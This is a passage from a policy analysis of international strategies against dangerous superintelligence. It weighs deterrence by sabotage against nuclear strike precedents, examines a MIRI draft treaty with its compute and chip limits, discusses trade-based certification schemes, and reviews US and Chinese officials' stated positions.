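If a state risks losing only the project itself, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if sabotage is very likely to work. Three RAND analysts, including Mazarr, similarly objected that a government would lose roughly as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

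Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose safer methods if others threatened the riskiest ones most severely. If it refused inspection and kept fortifying, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that deterrence can slow a programme or make it safer, but a much weaker argument that it can prevent one.

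### Seeing the programme and agreeing on a line

A government can punish a dangerous AI programme only if it can detect it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because a new algorithm can matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also fail to notice that Chinese engineers had found a better model design until it was too late. A state that discovers spying also can't tell whether the spy wants to check on its project or copy it.

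Inspection would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspections but cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it has no way to see. The state could instead threaten something else, such as assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but other states would regard that as blackmail.

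Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true and a fair reply to people who blame MAIM for the danger, but it is not evidence that MAIM would work.

The two sides must also know which activity would provoke an attack. Fully automated AI research is a clear idea, but companies approach it gradually, so a developer could automate a little more each month without ever giving a rival an obvious moment to strike. MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and that developers often improve a model's abilities after training it.

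In response, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But everybody notices a blackout, while no comparable event marks when AI takes over most of a laboratory's research.

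MIRI would move the line much earlier, to when a country makes advanced chips or gathers enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Other states could monitor these activities more easily, but they would also be forbidding a great deal of useful AI, so a government would find it harder to justify attacking a country that crossed the line.

### Whether the damage would last

Developers save copies of a model during training, so a company that discovers sabotage can resume from the last good copy. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres or move the work to other sites. In the war games that MIRI's analyst has attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. This slowed both projects, but nobody halted AI development, even when players used missiles.

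A war game reflects its designers' assumptions, but mutual sabotage that slowed both sides would still delay dangerous AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this delay as an advantage of deterrence, which they prefer to racing. They worry that AI-driven surveillance or better computer security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missiles, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

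Export controls and sabotage strengthen each other, because how long the damage from sabotage lasts depends mostly on access to chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A country that makes its own chips could eventually replace a destroyed cluster, but one that has to smuggle or rent them might not be able to.

### What sabotage and strikes did to nuclear programmes

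In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Iraq lost that route to plutonium, but it then built a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Saddam Hussein to pursue one more seriously.

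Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Obama administration officials estimated that it delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, while sceptics noted that Iran's output soon recovered.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 did far more physical damage. Israel and the United States probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges operating at Natanz and Fordow, according to *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. They also destroyed the country's only plant for turning uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. In July, the Pentagon claimed the attacks had delayed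 Iran's nuclear programme by one to two years, although its own intelligence agency had estimated only months in a leaked early assessment.

The higher estimate has held up better so far. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports what the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council in October 2026. He said his staff had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites since June 2025, about 16 months earlier. Part of that period followed a second round of attacks, in a war that began on 28 February 2026, so the first round can't be credited with the whole delay.

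However, nobody outside Iran can say where all of its enriched uranium is. Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for nine or ten bombs. The IAEA believes much of this is buried under the bombed site at Isfahan. ECFR reports that American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect an attempt to dig it out, but Iran may have moved some of it before the bombing. Iran also had nearly 4,000 centrifuges that were not running in June 2025, and some may still be usable.

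The attacks also left inspectors unable to track the programme. International guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency relied on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels but not what they were doing. By June it was warning of a "loss of continuity of knowledge", which Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains as a gap in monitoring so long that inspectors can no longer account for the material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that, as of 13 November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no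 other facility, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again only eight months after the first strikes. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although most experts thought it was years away from one. Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, told Congress in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity. The administration also gave other reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles and drones. Still, the episode suggests that a successful strike may not resolve the attacker's concerns for long, especially when the attacker can no longer see what is left of the programme.

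Much the same could happen with AI. A trained model is more like the buried uranium than the centrifuges, because bombing the data centre that trained it would not destroy copies stored elsewhere, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sabotage would have to come before training was complete, when evidence of danger would be weakest. A state that had lost one data centre would also have good reason to expel inspectors and hide the next.

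### Nuclear-armed rivals and weaker states

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when others attacked them, but MAIM is supposed to deter China and the United States, which both have them. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country with nuclear weapons can deter sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering whether to disable an American data centre would have to weigh that risk, and they might fear nuclear war more than possible domination by an American AI.

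The two-state game gives a rough idea of how much risk of nuclear war an attacker should accept. At the lower risks, a state that holds back while its rival races expects −14.5 points, so an attack with a 50% chance of ending the race is worth about 7 points. If nuclear war is as bad as an AI disaster, at −100 points, the attack makes sense only if it has less than about a 7% chance of leading to nuclear war. With the higher risks, the limit rises to about 12%. Few leaders could be sure of staying under either figure after bombing a nuclear power's most valuable data centres. The limit hardly matters against a country that cannot retaliate on that scale.

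Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. The attacker acts to disable a project that threatens it. But Wildeford and Delaney are concerned with retaliation by the victim. Secret sabotage reduces that risk, since the victim may not know whom to blame or even that anyone attacked, but it is also the kind most likely to cause only a short delay.

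Mazarr also objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The United States may not need to hit that many, because China has few very large AI data centres. China would have many more targets to hit in the United States. The side that is ahead in AI is therefore harder to stop by attack, which weakens the claim that deterrence under mutual assured malfunction would be mutual.

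A threat of force is more believable against a non-nuclear state whose programme depends on a few sites and imported chips. But no such state is currently close to building frontier AI on its own, and its suppliers could cut off chips or remote computing long before anyone considered an airstrike. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves rely on chip controls and security against terrorists and small "rogue" states, because deterrence works only on governments that weigh the consequences of their actions.

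Military strength and AI strength do not always go together. North Korea has nuclear weapons but little AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Both countries could be dangerous during an AI race even though neither has any chance of winning it.

### The dispute over resilience

RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, to watch each other closely and to stay roughly level. Both countries would disperse and protect their data centres and prepare their societies for AI-assisted attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes using resilience to deter conflict over AI, without disrupting American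 progress. MAIM relies on the vulnerability of data centres to keep the peace, but these proposals assume that it invites attack.

The case for deterrence or sabotage depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance would let one country subdue the other. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that the gap in capabilities matters more than reaching any particular threshold, and that China would probably keep its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. If they are right, there may never be a moment that justifies a strike. But if recursive self-improvement opens a large gap within months, a government that has promised not to attack will be under great pressure to break its promise.

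Resilience would protect a country from some of the harm a foreign AI could do, but it would not stop a careless state from building a dangerous one. Data centres that are hard to destroy are also hard to shut down from outside. A government that mainly feared losing control of AI would therefore have reason to want both its own data centres and its rival's to remain somewhat vulnerable.

Threats of sabotage create a further risk even if nobody carries them out. They work only if leaders believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and that belief may itself make war more likely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing in his newsletter Import AI (2025), finds this dilemma in RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Officials need to know about powerful AI to prepare for it, but those who are convinced of its power have more reason to strike first.

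## The case for a binding agreement enforced on states that stay out

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project decides for itself which projects are too dangerous and how much force it may use. Supporters of a binding agreement want states to settle those questions together beforehand. The states that joined would form a coalition, accept the same limits at home, and enforce them on one another and on states that refused to join. If this worked, it would no longer be true that no authority can force a holdout to stop, which is the fifth premise of the argument that others will build dangerous AI anyway.

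### What an agreement adds to national rules

An agreement could give each government reason to believe that its rivals have stopped too, because each side holds back only if the other does and inspectors can check. This matters most to governments that race because they distrust their rivals. In the two-state game with the higher risks, such a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 35% likely to do the same, and good inspections could raise its estimate above that figure. Inspections would not change the mind of a government that would rather race alone than see both sides stop.

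Inspectors could also help governments that cannot control their own developers, because an international body could supply the technical staff that those governments lack.

Joint control of the chip supply would affect even governments that want AI for power. American export controls alone leave China free to make its own chips and sell them abroad. If the United States and China both joined the agreement, a state that stayed out could not buy chips from Nvidia or Huawei, whether or not it thought AI was dangerous.

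A government that considers the warnings exaggerated, or one that has no AI industry of its own, might still join if members got chips, AI services and promises of protection. These benefits are less attractive to a government that wants an advantage over the others, because every member receives them.

Enforcement also becomes easier when more states regard it as legitimate. Sanctions by one country often fail because others keep trading with the target, and governments that helped write a rule are less likely to undermine it. Broad support would make it harder for any state to stay out, especially a small one that depends on trade. But the most detailed proposal so far would let two countries write the rules for everyone else.

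### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their agreement would halt progress towards it until researchers had worked out how to make it safe, which might take decades.

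The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. It also limits how many AI chips anyone may connect outside a monitored site.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
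| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Connecting AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody who stayed just under the chip limit could therefore train a small model in secret, but would need about two years to train a banned one. The new American rule on remote access, by comparison, starts at about 750 H100s.

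Developers have already passed the level at which the agreement would ban training. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, since nobody can recall the open-weight ones, but the lower limit on further training would stop owners from improving them much. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

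#### Chips and research

Each member would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Members would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The chips could keep running existing models, but if inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

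Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making them. The coalition's leaders could also cap annual production so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave.

Limits on hardware would soon fail if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep the same models out of reach. Governments would end up inspecting home computers. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

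The draft therefore bans research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. It would still allow work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if their estimate of the pace of research is right, a treaty that limited only chips would have to become more intrusive every year.

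#### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under it would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The council acts only by consensus, which is a serious weakness. Inspectors would always be present at declared sites, but they would need the council's approval for a surprise inspection anywhere else. Either of the two strongest members could therefore block a surprise inspection on its own territory and stop the council from finding that it had broken the agreement. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the draft lets a member act against a violation before the council has reviewed the case. So the two would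 still rely partly on the same threat of sabotage that already exists without an agreement, though they would have a shared definition of what they must not do.

#### A staged start

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, and adding stricter ones as political support grows. Members could also consolidate chips in phases. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to register within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following thirty. Phasing would give intelligence agencies time to improve their methods before they had to look for small clusters, but it would also give a cheating government time to hide chips.

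#### Measures against non-members

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the coalition. They would also need permission to sell those states any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. The coalition could therefore put pressure on an outsider's whole economy. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could end this too if necessary.

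If a state still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could freeze its assets, refuse visas to its citizens and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member that took such action would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

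Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action of this kind or treat it as aggression. A target state that had never joined would have made no such promise. The draft also bases these actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter's article on that right refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model counts as one.

#### How the agreement could fail

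Scher and colleagues name two main threats: a country outside the agreement and a secret programme run by a member state. Leaders who suspected either might decide it was safer to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. A new kind of AI that needed few chips would defeat the limits on hardware.

A member could also openly abandon the agreement, and it might be able to build dangerous AI quickly because it would still have its chips. If states destroyed their chips and closed the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, hoping that monitoring and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

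Scher and colleagues' design also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 they judged that those models could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Dario Amodei has since reported that Claude speeds up Anthropic's work on its next models, which suggests this judgement may already be out of date. If so, members would have to monitor what models do as well as who trains them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more invasive.

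### Yudkowsky and Soares on nations that reject a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think most states would accept a ban without pressure. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a leader who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would have nothing to gain by building it and would want to help stop others.

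Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who expect some country to defect are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. That leader closely resembles the state in the two-state game with the lower risks. But Yudkowsky and Soares think other states could stop him without changing his mind. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made clear they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, he would probably not risk a confrontation. In the game, a penalty of more than 4.5 points would be enough to deter the state.

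They would allow the coalition to use military force if a state pressed ahead, and to accept a war if that state chose to escalate. They want members to say so plainly in advance to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

This threat would be believable only if the members themselves were nearly certain of the danger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%. With a 10% chance of disaster, a state in the game expects −1 point from racing alone, so it slightly prefers mutual restraint. A government with those beliefs might well sign a treaty, but it would be reluctant to risk war with a nuclear power to enforce one.

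Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has never used them because it knows nobody would win a nuclear war. This suggests that defiant states still act to preserve themselves, but international law didn't stop North Korea from building the weapons, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence would itself be fatal. They also cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, although the attacks left inspectors unable to account for Iran's uranium.

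### Certifying countries and restricting their trade

A milder approach would let frontier development continue under common safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each to regulate its own companies. A country would qualify if it had adopted the international standards and could enforce them.

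Their example of a standard uses some of the same quantities as the MIRI draft but is much less strict. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas MIRI would ban such training. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Members would refuse to import goods made with any AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and AI models to those countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country could fail certification because its regulations were too lax or because it did not enforce them.

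Aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator doesn't. Trager and colleagues also borrow from shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

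Countries too poor to build their own regulator could ask the new organization to monitor companies for them. The United States and China would use their own regulators, so foreign inspectors would stay out of the leading laboratories, which would reduce the risk of an inspector leaking trade secrets.

#### The reasoning behind climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus analyzed such trade penalties for climate policy in 2015. A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it does best to let others make the cuts. Voluntary agreements therefore attract few members or require little of them. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff was meant to make staying out more expensive than joining, so it would not depend on the carbon in each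 product. In his model, only coalitions that did very little were stable without penalties, but small tariffs could sustain a large club that cut emissions deeply.

An example with invented numbers shows why the members' share of world trade matters. Suppose a state gains 4.5 points by staying outside an AI agreement, but loses 1 point for every 10% of world trade that the members account for. Members with 40% of world trade could not induce that state to join, but members with 50% could. If a member with 10% then left, the penalty would fall to 4 points, and other members might gain by leaving too.

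Enforcement is usually weak because punishing an offender also hurts the country that does it, so each government hopes another will act. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter version of their scheme, in which countries would have to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they could be certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically unless governments acted to stop them. They cite research showing that treaties with trade or financial penalties are more likely to achieve their aims. But the stricter version would take more political will to launch, and they warn that if a large market left, others could follow until only the weaker version, or nothing, remained.

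A climate club that covers 80% of emissions achieves most of its purpose, but an agreement on dangerous AI could fail because of one outsider. A tariff can also cancel out the money a country saves by ignoring climate policy, whereas a government that expects AI to bring it military dominance might accept a large loss of trade, especially if it has a big market at home. Trade penalties are better suited to governments that doubt the danger or don't want to pay for safety.

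#### Problems with certification

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of timber, but they cannot see which AI model helped to design a machine part. Companies would have to document the AI used by all their suppliers, and dishonest ones could leave it out.

Countries would also have to agree on minimum standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that jurisdictions in the second tier of AI development regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. Most of the others would therefore have to rewrite their rules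 before applying a common limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP.

The most important gap is that certification would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in private companies and think military arms control will take longer. They may be right about the order, but a government that wanted power could get its country certified under the civilian standards, buy chips freely, and use them in a military programme that the standards did not cover.

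### How many states each design needs

| Design | Who could start it | Which states it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Both, and in practice the main chip suppliers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An alliance of major powers | Enough powerful states to deter any holdout |
| Trager and colleagues | A small group of like-minded states | A few very large markets and the main chip exporters |

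The MIRI draft agreement can begin with two states but aims for worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also halted but the two countries enforced nothing on others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Other countries have acquired a significant share of the world's AI compute since 2022, about 18% by Epoch AI's count. Most of it depends on American chips, which would give the coalition strong leverage over those countries.

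Any of these designs would be hard to make work without China. A coalition that excluded it could protect its own markets and restrict sales to smaller states. But China is the strongest rival to American developers, has its own chip industry and a huge domestic market, and could supply chips to other holdouts as its factories improved. A coalition without the United States would be even less likely to succeed, because most frontier developers and most of the world's AI compute would be outside it.

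Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear policy. Taiwan does not belong to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would also have to cooperate, because the chip industry depends on their equipment, memory or materials.

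### Objections to AI treaties

Some critics reject the idea of a binding agreement altogether. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that American leadership would make AI safer than treaties would. Thierer (2023) made a broader case against global control in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

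#### Lost benefits

McBride and Thierer say that AI already speeds up science, improves health care and strengthens cyber defences, and that the United States gains the most from it. Thierer adds that strict controls could create new dangers by depriving people of technology that would have protected them from existing ones.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead in AI, but argue that people could keep using existing models and developers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as medicine. Trager and colleagues have an easier answer because their design would license frontier models and could help poorer countries get access to them.

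Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the size of AI's benefits as well as the danger. The two-state game left out any benefit from AI that both states share. Suppose successful AI would also bring each of them *B* points, whoever won. When both race and the chance of disaster is *q*, each expects *B*(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, compared with 0 if both hold back for ever. At *q* = 20%, racing is better if *B* is above 25 points, and at *q* = 10% if it is above about 11. A temporary halt is easier to justify because it delays the benefits instead of cancelling them. People who expect AI to cure most diseases soon will still think a delay of decades would be a great loss.

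#### Cheating

McBride and Thierer argue that states break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states. They expect that if the United States accepted limits, others would try to catch up. They note that China refused to sign even a non-binding statement on military AI. They also doubt that any government would give foreigners the access to models, data and code that monitoring requires.

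Proponents reply that they do not expect states to trust one another. The MIRI draft provides for inspectors, protects informants, and lets members leave or retaliate if they catch another state cheating. McBride and Thierer concede that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because the components are scarce or hard to obtain. Advanced AI chips also come from very few factories. The two critics think frontier training is quickly becoming cheaper, a problem MIRI's research ban is meant to address.

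Giving inspectors access to training runs is a harder problem. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to show officials all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, although the officials could not take copies. Few companies would accept that today. Certification avoids much of the difficulty by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, but a suspicious rival state would then have to trust that regulator.

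#### Concentrated power

Thierer fears that global controls would limit people's liberties and require mass surveillance. McBride and Thierer worry that other countries could use an agreement to make the United States weaken its protection of free speech.

The MIRI draft gives some reason for concern about liberty, because governments would monitor training runs and keep track of researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would be much worse for liberty, because a private company would probably build it and between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that a narrow mandate and openness about its use would reduce abuse.

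This reply compares the agreement with the worst outcome of a race and mostly leaves out the position of smaller members. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and everyone else would have to follow the new terms. A government in Brazil or India might share the fear of superintelligence and still refuse to join under that rule. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the governing board to states with and without frontier AI, and more countries would probably accept that as fair. But it would be harder for a larger board to respond quickly to a new danger.

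#### The risk of war

Thierer accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses of AI, but warns that reducing one existential risk can increase another, such as war. He prefers constant dialogue, informal standards and cooperation among professional bodies, while the United States keeps up with its adversaries' capabilities. That approach might help governments that lack expertise or doubt the danger, but it gives a government that wants dominance no reason to stop.

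Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could also cause wars, for example if one country's AI threatened to make another's nuclear deterrent useless. Because an unclear threat is more likely to lead to a mistake, they spell out when members may use force. If the United States and China both kept to the agreement, neither would have reason to attack the other over AI, which would remove the most dangerous confrontation.

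A nuclear-armed state that stayed out would still be a difficult case. Russia, for example, could threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on its data centres. But it depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, so the coalition could refuse to sell it any, and would need to consider force only if Russia found another source.

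## Whether the United States and China would stop if the other did

A binding agreement would need both the United States and China, and inspections would help only if each was willing to stop once it knew the other had stopped. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either country is willing to do so.

Neither government appears to have publicly offered to limit frontier AI if the other did the same, so nobody has tested the question directly. The available evidence is what leaders say about limits, what they have agreed so far, and how their governments and companies behave.

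### What American officials say

President Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). He called the technology almost completely good, but said it has some bad elements that need careful management. Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not only the vastly superhuman systems that researchers call superintelligence.

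A president who sees AI as almost completely good probably thinks disaster is unlikely. In the two-state game, a state that believes this gains by racing even if its rival holds back.

Trump also gave a different reason for refusing limits at his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that is his objection, he might accept guardrails that slowed China equally. But Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reports that he had said earlier that month that "whoever wins AI, wins", and if he believes that, he wants more than parity.

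The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China and sounds more open to cooperation. In a speech on 10 November he said the two countries should be realistic about their differences but guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

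Bessent's two statements are compatible if the talks are only about managing competition, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said they are. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position rules out an international regulator, though not clearly a deal between the two governments. However, no senior American official seems to have proposed a deal that would limit what either country builds.

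American policy could change. After the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, who wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. A new Congress could pass domestic limits, but Trump could veto them, and only a president can negotiate a treaty. Chinese officials would also have to consider whether the next president would keep the treaty.

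### What Chinese officials say

Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. He said so at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He said it again in Shenzhen, where he asked for closer coordination with the United States on safety risks. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai.

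Hardly anyone opposes the goal of human control, and Bessent describes it in almost the same words. A government can sincerely want human control and still build more powerful AI as fast as possible if it believes its engineers can keep control. At the APEC summit, Xi also described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth and urged other countries to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

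Beijing responded with hostility to calls for a slowdown. Two days after Dario Amodei published his September essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. But the essay had also asked for continued limits on chip sales to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. The ministry's reply is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally and relaxed the chip controls.

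China regulates AI strictly at home. The Bulgarian news report *Китай отговори* (Vesti.bg) says Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that uncontrolled abuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. It adds that Chinese leaders treat domestic control and international competition as separate matters and are not inclined to accept outside limits on development.

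China's domestic AI rules mostly cover content, algorithms and public order, so they do little to limit how capable a model may become. They do show that Beijing can make its companies obey, which many governments could not be sure of doing. The Communist Party worries about losing control of information, which gives it reason to worry about losing control of AI too. It is hard to tell from its leaders' speeches whether they make that connection.

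China has also proposed its own international bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. More recently, according to The Daily Jagran (2026), Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia and India. He presented them as a way for developing countries to avoid depending on expensive Western systems. Such bodies would spread AI more widely and give China influence over standards, but they would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

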